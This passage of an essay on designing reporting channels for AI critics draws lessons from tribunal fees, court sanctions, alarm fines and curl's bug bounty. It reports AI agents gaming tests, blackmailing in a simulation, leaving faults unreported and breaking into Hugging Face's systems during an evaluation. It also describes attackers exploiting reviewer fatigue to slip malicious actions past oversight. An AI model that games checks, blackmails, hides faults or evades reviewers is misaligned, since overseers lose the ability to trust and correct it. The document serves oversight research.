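| Reporting tool | 15.0 percent |
| Policy | 9.7 percent |
| Both | 5.3 percent |

With both, six of the eight models never cheated, and the agents solved about as many problems as before. Gomez summarises an earlier experiment, from 2025, in which a reporting channel reduced the rate of harmful actions in a simulated blackmail scenario from 38.73 percent to 1.21 percent across ten models.

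In 153 of the 154 reports in the 2026 experiment, the agent named the real fault. But this is little evidence about false alarms, because every problem in the runs with a reporting tool was faulty, so an agent that reported every task would have looked honest. Gomez also gave the tool only to agents working alone, with no competitor to accuse, and notes that the results of Ye and Steinhardt do not settle whether agents would abuse such a channel in other settings.

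The agents also left many faults unreported, although reporting carried no penalty. They used the tool in 16.4 percent of runs when they had only the tool and in 26.4 percent when they also had the policy. Across both sets of runs, a monitor that read the agents' reasoning and code comments correctly identified the fault 38.2 percent of the time, and adding the reports raised this to 48.3 percent. An overseer should therefore keep monitoring agents that have a reporting channel. The instructions also told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so some of the improvement may come from that advice. Although the tool promised human review, the experiment did not test whether a guaranteed pause would make agents more willing to report.

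Training can also erode reporting. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents with collective rewards, agents faced pressure from others to join a cyberattack. They kept refusing throughout training, but their reports to humans collapsed and did not recover. Until late in training, the agents still considered alerting the evaluation team in their reasoning in at least 97 percent of runs. One suggested explanation is that training did not reward reports, though the experiments don't isolate the cause. If it is right, agents could still fail to report even after an overseer removes every penalty for flagging.

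### A ladder for machine whistleblowing

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graduated process for AI systems that report wrongdoing by the company that made or deployed them. The design has four parts: monitoring for rule breaches, authorised reporting channels, screening and verification, and protection against retaliation and abuse.

Reports normally go first to the company's compliance office. The next levels are an independent auditor and a regulator. An urgent report can skip the compliance office, and any report can move up if that office doesn't act within a set time. The system replaces the reporter's name with a pseudonym. Only designated investigators can look up the real identity, and the system logs each time they do.

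This deals well with an overseer who ignores a warning. The five-step ladder above leaves that problem open if the reviewers all work for the company that wants the action to go ahead. But the formal rules could punish honest reporters. They protect a report only if the most reliable evidence on file doesn't contradict it, and the accused company may control the logs that serve as evidence. If a report fails that test and reveals confidential material, the rules sanction it as an unauthorised disclosure, even if the reporter used an authorised channel. A reporter who goes straight to the auditor faces the same treatment if the case turns out not to be urgent.

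Slavkovik and colleagues call the design a sketch and have not tested it. A safer rule would penalise disclosures made outside the authorised channels but treat a mistaken report made through them as a rejected flag.

### When a pause does harm or comes too late

The earlier formula for when a review is worthwhile, p > c/D, already includes delay in c. Delay matters little for most actions, but an AI system that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records, or while balancing a power grid, could cause serious harm. If a pause does 50 units of damage on average, c rises from 1 to 51. With D at 1,000, pausing is then worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is above 5.1 percent, instead of 0.1 percent. Below that, the automated checks should run while the action continues, and the overseer should pause it only if the checks support the flag.

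The overseer can reduce the harm caused by a pause by requiring the acting system to specify in advance where it can stop safely and how long it can wait there. The acting system could avoid review by exaggerating the harm of waiting, so a person should approve these limits before the work begins.

Holding an action before it starts works even against a danger that would take only a second to unfold. But the ladder is too slow when the danger comes from something already running, such as a program copying itself across a network, because even eleven minutes of automated checks could be too long. In these cases, the overseer can have software cut the program's network access first, then use the checks to decide whether to restore it. As with TCAS, this is reasonable only if the emergency response is easy to undo.

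Some serious incidents leave time for people to act. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. According to Gomez, OpenAI concluded that its monitors would have flagged the activity more than a day before the breach if they had been running on those evaluations. That would have been enough time for human review.

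### Exaggerating severity to skip steps

Any fast route through the ladder gives flaggers a reason to call their warnings urgent. If urgent flags go straight to a human and 1 percent of the 10,000 false flags are marked urgent, the number that humans must read rises from 58 to about 157. If 10 percent are marked urgent, it rises to about 1,050. Slavkovik and colleagues' ladder depends on a test for urgency that they don't define.

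The overseer could again decide in advance which kinds of action qualify for immediate human review. A flag against deleting the only backup could go straight to a human, whatever severity the flagger reports. Flags about urgent dangers in actions that look routine would still have to wait.

In those cases, a claim of urgency could trigger an immediate hold without bringing in a human reviewer any sooner. The recheck and the second critic would run at the same time, and the hold would end after ten minutes unless both upheld the flag. Exaggerating urgency would then delay harmless work and use more computing, but it would not add to the queue for human review. The penalty described earlier for exaggerating severity would also help.

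### Reviewers who stop looking

Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss them without reading. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests make reviewers less careful until they respond by reflex. Reviewers may also trust the automated verdict so much that they stop forming their own view. On the ladder, they could then uphold every warning the second critic passes on, which would block 50 harmless actions in the example.

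Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how fatigue affects a reviewer checking 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until it reaches its capacity, a set number of reviews. Each further review makes it two percentage points less reliable, down to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 50 reviews, 39 percent of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer checked every action, compared with 22 percent under the best policy, which sent the reviewer 72 percent of actions.

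This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and no human reviewers took part. But it suggests comparing the ladder with a system in which humans read every flag. In the worked example, the ladder sends 7.7 of the nine true flags to a human. Reading all 10,009 flags catches more catastrophes only if tired reviewers still recognise over 85 percent of the true ones. Under Turan's formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 who read them all without a break would catch about two of the nine. Real reviewers rest, so the formula exaggerates the loss, but a human who receives a flag may not read it carefully.

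An attacker can also exploit reviewer fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the system sent 88 percent of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40 percent of the time. When it sent only 26 percent, the attack did not work until there were about 100 harmless actions, and it reached its maximum success rate of about 80 percent by 250. Sending fewer routine actions to the reviewer therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

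*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving reviewers between tasks before they tire and having them do some of the work without AI to keep their skills. It also recommends that nobody review an output whose approval would benefit them. For catastrophe flags, this rules out the team waiting for the flagged action to finish, even though its members may be the quickest to understand the warning.

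## What fees, sanctions and bans did to reporting in practice

Courts, police forces, regulators and software projects have all tried to deter baseless reports by people. The number of reports alone can't show whether a deterrent worked, because it doesn't separate false reports from true ones. Suppose 100 reports include 20 true ones, and a fee cuts the total to 40, of which 12 are true. The fee has deterred false reports more than true ones, raising the true share from 20 to 30 percent, but it has also deterred eight true reports. Few of the institutions described here recorded both the total and the share that proved true.

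### Fees for bringing a claim

Employment tribunals in Great Britain decide disputes between workers and employers. Until July 2013, bringing a claim was free. The government then introduced one fee for lodging a claim and another before the hearing (Thompsons Solicitors, *Tribunal fees prevent access to justice*). Type A claims generally needed little preparation and a very short hearing, and cost a single claimant £390 in total. All other claims, including unfair dismissal and discrimination, were type B and cost £1,200. The government justified the fees as a way to move some of the cost of the system away from taxpayers, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The price of Justice* (2017). Ministers also expected the fees to discourage weak claims.

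Over the long term, the number of claims fell by 66 to 70 percent. The share of claims that succeeded also fell, though it should have risen if the fees had mainly discouraged weak claims. Salter and Bryden (2017) conclude that the statistics do not support the argument that fees weeded out weak claims. The number of true claims seems to have fallen at least as steeply as the number of false ones.

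The success rate is an imperfect guide, because many strong claims settle before a hearing. From 2014 workers also had to contact a conciliation service before claiming, which may have settled some disputes before they reached a tribunal. But claims by individuals more than doubled within a year of the fees ending in July 2017, even though the conciliation rule stayed in force, so the fees probably account for much of the earlier fall.

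The threshold formula suggests why the fees did not select for strong claims. Suppose a worker is owed £500 in wages, pays £390 in fees and recovers the fees from the employer if the claim succeeds. Ignoring settlements and legal bills, claiming is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 390/890, or about 44 percent. For an unfair dismissal claim worth £10,000, with fees of £1,200, the threshold is 1,200/11,200, or about 11 percent. The fees thus deterred small claims more than weak ones. If employers paid only half of the awards, both thresholds would double, to 88 and 21 percent.

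In 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled the fees unlawful in a case brought by the trade union UNISON. In *Unison, Regina (on The Application of) v Lord Chancellor*, the court found the fall in claims "so sharp, so substantial, and so sustained" that a significant number of people must have found the fees unaffordable. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2017) summarises the court's reasoning that Parliament gave employees rights because employers have more economic power, and that those rights are effective only if employees can enforce them. Even an affordable fee, the court said, can prevent access to justice if the sum at stake is so small that no sensible person would pay to pursue it. The court also found that the fees indirectly discriminated against women. Local Government Lawyer's *Union wins Supreme Court battle over imposition of fees in employment tribunals* (2017) reports that UNISON predicted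 the government would have to refund more than £27 million.

A fee can discourage an AI critic from making small claims, as it does people, although the critic can't be too poor to pay. If an overseer rewards flags in proportion to the harm they prevent and charges the same fee for each, the critic will need more confidence to report a smaller danger than a larger one. The overseer wants this only if the fee matches the resources a review uses.

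### Sanctions for baseless lawsuits

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes people who sign court papers responsible for what the papers claim. A 1983 amendment required judges to sanction lawyers and litigants who had not made reasonable inquiries before filing. The usual sanction was an order to pay the other side's legal fees. Tobias, in *Environmental Litigation and Rule 11*, counts more than 1,000 reported opinions applying the amended rule. He argues that the amended rule produced much unnecessary litigation about sanctions and that judges applied it inconsistently.

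Tobias considers civil rights plaintiffs and their lawyers especially disadvantaged, because a lack of resources can make them risk-averse. In the terms used earlier, the same sanction raises their threshold more than a large company's.

Studies disagree about whether judges also sanctioned civil rights plaintiffs more readily. In 1989, a task force in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, reported from a small sample that judges granted about 47 percent of requests to sanction civil rights plaintiffs, compared with about 8 percent for other plaintiffs. Two years later, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, examined five district courts and did not find that judges applied the sanctions rule disproportionately to civil rights plaintiffs who had lawyers. Neither study measured how many people with good cases never sued, which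 matters more for measuring suppression.

In 1993 another amendment let judges decide whether to impose a sanction and gave parties a 21-day "safe harbor" to withdraw a disputed filing without penalty. *Hindsight, Regret, & Safe Harbors* (2004) argues from economic theory that the softer rule should have led to more frivolous lawsuits, because it made them cheaper.

Judges did not report such an increase. In *Report of a Survey of United States District Judges' Experiences and Views* (Rauma and Willging, 2005), 85 percent of judges called groundless litigation a small problem or no problem, 25 percentage points more than in a survey ten years earlier. In 2004, before the survey, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to restore mandatory sanctions (Trial Ad Notes, *District judges surveyed re Rule 11*, 2005). Among the judges surveyed, 91 percent opposed mandatory sanctions and 86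 percent supported the 21-day period. These percentages appear in *Facts About "LARA"*, a Center for Justice & Democracy fact sheet opposing the bill.

This is weak evidence that the softer rule worked better. The judges gave impressions rather than counts, and in the mid-1990s Congress had separately restricted lawsuits by shareholders and prisoners. Judges may also favour whichever rule is in force. In a survey around 1990, when the stricter rule was in force, about 80 percent wanted to keep it. The later answers do suggest that softening the sanctions didn't cause the large increase in baseless lawsuits that the simplest theory predicts.

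The right to withdraw would suit catastrophe flags. Suppose an upheld flag earns 9 and a rejected one loses 1, so flagging is worthwhile only if the chance of real danger is above 10 percent. A flagger that puts the chance at 5 percent stays silent, because flagging would lose it 0.5 on average. Now suppose the flagger can withdraw without penalty after the acting system replies, and that the reply clears up 80 percent of false alarms, for instance by showing that a backup exists. If the reply doesn't clear up the concern, the chance of real danger rises to about 21 percent and the flagger persists. Flagging now gains 0.26 on average, so the overseer hears a warning that the flagger would otherwise have withheld.

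A flagger that wants to obstruct could hold up an action and withdraw at the last moment. A short deadline for withdrawing would limit this, and so would a small fee that the flagger pays even if it withdraws. With a fee of 0.1, the honest flagger in the example still gains 0.16.

### Fines for false burglar alarms

Burglar alarms have a base-rate problem much like that of catastrophe flags. Police in Memphis, Tennessee, responded to nearly 62,500 alarm calls in 2016 and found only 458 valid, according to Security Sales & Integration's *False Alarm Fine Increase Led to Reduction in Dispatches, Memphis Police Say* (2018). They spent about 64,000 hours and more than $1.7 million on these responses, or about $3,700 for each valid alarm. In Arlington, Texas, alarms made up 19 percent of police dispatches in 2001, and 99 percent of alarms over the preceding years were false, according to the Center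 for Problem-Oriented Policing.

Many American cities fine the owners of alarms that go off without cause. *Reducing False Security Alarm Calls for Police Service* tracked 414 alarm permits, all issued by one city in 1991, until 1997. False alarms per system fell while the fines were in force, but part of the drop may have come from owners learning to use their systems better over those six years. In Memphis, false alarms fell by 20 percent after the city increased its fines.

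False alarms fell more where cities also required someone to check the alarm. In Los Angeles, false dispatches fell from 102,000 in 2003 to about 42,000 eight years later (Security Sales & Integration, *Ordinance Cuts 60% of False Dispatches in L.A.*). The city had introduced rising fines and begun to require verification before police answered a third alarm at a place with two false ones in the same year. In Sandy Springs, Georgia, false alarms fell by 77 percent in the first month of a law that combined fines with a ban on responding to burglar alarms unless video, audio or a person on the spot confirmed a crime (Atlanta Journal-Constitution). Police in Little Rock, Arkansas, particularly credited a rule requiring two calls before a dispatch, which gives the owner a chance to judge the alarm (SecurityInfoWatch). The city sends help to fire and medical alarms immediately.

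Part of the fall in false alarms can come from a change in what the police count. Baltimore County's false alarms fell from 86,499 in 1998 to 75,758 in 1999, after it introduced fines of $50 to $1,000. Security Sales & Integration's *Baltimore County Law Cuts False Alarm Rate by 12%* notes that many owners had started telephoning to cancel false alarms and avoid the fine. Those alarms still went off, but for the police a cancelled alarm is nearly as good as no alarm, and the system can still alert them to a real burglary.

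Fines seem to work best on mistakes that alarm owners can prevent. After Chapel Hill, North Carolina, began enforcing its fines for false alarms in July 2014, police responded to 35 percent fewer alarms than in the same months of 2013, but false fire alarms fell less. A fire official suggested that most police alarms result from human error, such as entering the code too slowly, while most fire alarms result from faults in the system (Security Sales & Integration's *Chapel Hill Ordinance Credited With Lowering False Alarms*). Similarly, a penalty gives an AI critic a reason to run an available check, but it doesn't help if the critic has no way to get the evidence it needs.

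None of these figures shows whether valid alarms fell too. In Memphis, losing every valid alarm would have lowered the number of calls by less than 1 percent, so a fall in the total would hide the loss. Fines are less likely to suppress valid alarms than valid reports from people, because an alarm goes off automatically whatever the fine. But an owner who fears the fine may leave the system switched off, and under a rule like the one in Sandy Springs, police don't respond to a real burglary if nobody can confirm it.

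### Bars on repeat claimants

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people whose information leads to large penalties for breaking securities law. In fiscal year 2024 it awarded more than $255 million to 47 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The average was about $5.4 million, although two people shared about $98 million. A tip that takes $50 worth of effort and would earn the average award if it succeeded is worth sending when its chance of success is above about one in 100,000.

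The SEC can permanently bar anyone who submits three or more award claims that it finds frivolous or lacking a plausible connection between the tip and the case. It barred five claimants in fiscal year 2025, according to its *FY25 annual whistleblower report*, and one the year before.

The bars do little to reduce the number of tips. In 2024 the SEC received about 25,000 whistleblower tips, and two people sent about 14,000 of them. The same two had sent about 7,000 of about 18,000 the year before, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC whistleblower program topping out*. Without them, the total would have been about 11,000 in both years. The power to bar someone depends on frivolous claims for an award, which follow a successful case, so a person can send thousands of useless tips without making a claim that counts towards a bar.

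There have been too few bars to tell whether the threat deters anyone. Total tips, complaints and referrals, which include more than whistleblower tips, rose by almost 19 percent to a record 53,753 in fiscal year 2025, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC announces 2025 enforcement results*.

A limit on the number of tips per person would have removed more than half of the whistleblower tips in 2024 while affecting only two people. Such a limit works when a few identifiable people send most of the tips. It fails when thousands of strangers each send one report, and it would fail against many copies of a model if each copy had its own limit.

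### Cheap machine-written reports

The curl project maintains a free program for transferring data that has an estimated 30 billion installations. In 2019 it began a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. By July 2025 the bounty had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, according to *Death by a thousand slops*, a blog post by curl's lead developer (Stenberg 2025). By then about 20 percent of reports were what he calls AI slop, and only 5 percent of the year's reports had identified a genuine vulnerability.

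Before AI, finding something to report took considerable effort. Language models removed most of that effort, while the rewards still ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. In *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier (2026) reports that Stenberg believes this is why every report claimed to be critical. One convincing report from May 2025 described an attack on a function that did not exist in curl and included faked output from a debugging tool.

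Three or four members of curl's seven-person security team spent half an hour to three hours each on every report, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. When about one report in six was genuine, the team spent 9 to 72 hours for each real flaw. When 5 percent were genuine, it spent 30 to 240 hours. Most members were volunteers, and some had only three hours a week for curl.

Stenberg tried several deterrents before he ended the rewards:

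- A form required reporters to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it.
- The project banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day.
- HackerOne, the website that handled the reports, lowered the reputation of people whose reports curl rejected. Experienced users had something to lose, but newcomers did not.
- Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. The project had warned that it would "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting its time (*curl Removes Bug Bounties*).

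People also suggested an entry fee, refundable for genuine reports. Stenberg agreed that it would probably slow the flood of reports, but he thought it was hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting the money, and he did not want the trouble of managing it.

The amount of any reward would matter as much as the fee. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 for a report and paying $20 if it proved genuine. The reporter would gain or lose $10, so reporting would be worthwhile only above a 50 percent chance of being right. With a refundable $10 fee and the old minimum reward of $500, the threshold would be 10/510, or about 2 percent. With a refundable fee and no reward, reporters would risk $10 and gain no money, so only those who cared about curl's security or their own standing would report.

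In January 2026 the curl project received seven reports within 16 hours, and none described a vulnerability (TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*). The project ended its bug bounty at the end of the month, saying that the bounty gave people too strong an incentive to invent problems in bad faith.

There was an initial drop in reports by 12 February, although some slop had already reached the new inbox (Stenberg's *Daniel's week*, February 2026). But the bounty had closed just as curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and some people may not have found the new address. Stenberg raised this possibility in *curl security moves again* (2026), when he announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

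The reports then came back in greater numbers, but they were much better.

| Period | Reports | Share that were genuine vulnerabilities | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5 percent | Up to $10,000 |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15 to 16 percent | None |
| May 2026 | More than one a day | No figure, but Stenberg called the quality higher than ever | None |

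Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) gives the April figures, and his *The pressure* (2026) gives the May figures. On one day in May, the project received 18 reports. Two years earlier, it had taken two months to receive that many (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, May 2026).

Ending the rewards can't explain the whole improvement. Almost every report now involved AI, and the tools had become better at finding real flaws. Stenberg asked other projects, including Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python, whether they saw the same trends, and many said yes. This informal poll suggests that better tools contributed more than curl's rule change. Money was also not the only reason for bad reports. In February, a member of Stenberg's audience said that such reports had risen by 600 percent at a project that had never offered a bounty.

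True reports continued after payment ended. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that by November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, as many as the genuine flaws credited to the bounty between 2019 and July 2025. There might have been more with rewards, but there is no sign of the heavy suppression that followed tribunal fees. Honest reporters lose nothing by reporting without a reward, whereas a fee makes them pay in advance.

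The maintainers' work did not get easier as the reports improved. At one report a day, with 15 percent of them genuine, the team would get about one real vulnerability a week and six reports that were not vulnerabilities, up from about two in early 2025. Many of these six described ordinary bugs worth fixing, but Stenberg wrote in May that he spent almost all his days on security reports and worried about his colleagues' health.

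The project then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026, except from customers with support contracts. About one report arrived anyway, by email. Stenberg (2026) said the maintainers felt relief within days and regained time for other work. When the month ended, he did not know whether the pause had exposed users to attacks. By autumn, reports were overwhelming the team again.

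From 26 October the project asked people to submit less serious reports in public, so that outsiders could help assess them, and kept only serious ones private. More than 90 percent of reports had been less serious. Stenberg considered dismissing the least serious reports, but reporters can appeal to the organisation that oversees the numbering of vulnerabilities. One such dispute began in February, brought three requests to justify curl's decision and ended in curl's favour in June. An overseer that lets flaggers appeal will need to limit how often it has to justify the same decision.

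In November a scanning service from the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found three that weren't bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Most of the false claims exaggerated a real fault instead of inventing one. A penalty for invented faults would have applied to few of them, while a penalty on every rejected claim would have discouraged reports of 36 bugs that curl wanted to fix.

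In September, an Anthropic researcher using the same service had reported one of curl's worst flaws in years. Under rare conditions, it could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and moved the next release up by two weeks. If they had already banned the service for a low success rate, they might have learned of the flaw much later.

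Stenberg now asks reporters to do more of the work themselves. He thinks a good report begins with a short explanation by a person who understands the flaw, includes a program that reproduces it, and suggests a repair. This makes unfounded reports harder to write and doesn't charge anyone for being wrong, though it would also exclude a reporter who suspects a danger but can't demonstrate it.

### Protecting people who report in good faith

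The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, protects pilots, air traffic controllers and others who report hazards and mistakes, including their own. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, pays for the system but generally can't use the reports against the people who send them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

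A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA discovers the violation by other means, provided the pilot has not committed another violation in the previous five years. This rewards disclosure without protecting deliberate violations.

The FAA started its own reporting scheme in 1975, but many pilots didn't trust an agency that could punish them, so NASA took over. The system has since collected more than two million reports. Many come from people who want the legal protection, but these reports can still describe real hazards.

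An overseer may still need some deterrent despite this success. A safety report usually describes something that has already happened, and it doesn't stop a flight, so a useless one takes up only an analyst's time. A false catastrophe flag may also delay urgent work. The number of reports also doesn't show how many accidents the system prevented, because aviation became safer for many other reasons over the same period.

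Reporters who lack such protection are often punished even when they are right. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Among employees who revealed a fraud under their own names, 82 percent said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The sample covers prominent cases and relies on the employees' accounts, so it doesn't show how often ordinary complaints lead to retaliation.

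Retaliation works like a fee because it also falls on people whose reports are true. Suppose retaliation would cost an employee $500,000 and has an 82 percent chance of happening. The expected loss is then $410,000. Even if a successful tip earned the SEC's average award of $5.4 million, reporting would be financially worthwhile only if the tip had more than about an 8 percent chance of success. With an award of $500,000, the threshold would be 82 percent. Most people who see wrongdoing can't expect any award, so their threshold depends on how much they value stopping it.

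Payments can offset some of this loss. In health care, where US law often gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in the study by Dyck and colleagues, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The study found no sign that the payments increased frivolous lawsuits. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, but the comparison suggests that large rewards needn't produce many false claims when making a claim takes real work and a court examines it. Curl's much smaller reward attracted many false reports because a machine could write one in minutes.

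For AI systems, the reporting ladder that Slavkovik and colleagues propose would offer some protection from retaliation through pseudonyms and independent channels.

### What changes when the flagger is a model

An AI critic does not need protection from poverty or dismissal, but training can discourage it from giving warnings, much as retaliation discourages people, even if no one intends this. If human raters prefer critics that don't hold up their work, a critic gets a lower reward for true warnings as well as false ones. The overseer can guard against this by separating the people who reward the critic from those who benefit when the action goes ahead, much as aviation separates NASA, which collects safety reports, from the FAA, which enforces the rules.

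When a fee or fear of retaliation silences some employees, a bolder or richer colleague may still report the danger. But if training makes a model too reluctant to flag dangers, every copy is equally reluctant, and there is no bolder copy to report them. An overseer who relies on penalties should therefore train several critics under different penalties and watch for dangers that only the least cautious one reports.

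An overseer can measure how much penalties suppress warnings from a model far more easily than a court or regulator can measure such effects in people, because it can test critics trained under different penalties on the same planted dangers. Nobody could run the same employment disputes with and without tribunal fees.

Shame and bans add little when the flagger is an AI inside the overseer's own system, because the overseer can retrain or replace it. They matter more when outsiders send in flags using their own AI tools, as happened to the curl project. The outsiders decide what to submit and can open new accounts, so the overseer has to aim the deterrent at the person or company behind the tool and should not rely on them to admit using it.

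The FAA's protection for pilots who report honest mistakes is worth copying in model training. If a model reports an error in its own earlier action, the overseer can waive the penalty for that error. The waiver should cover only unintentional errors, though intent is harder to establish for a model than for a pilot.
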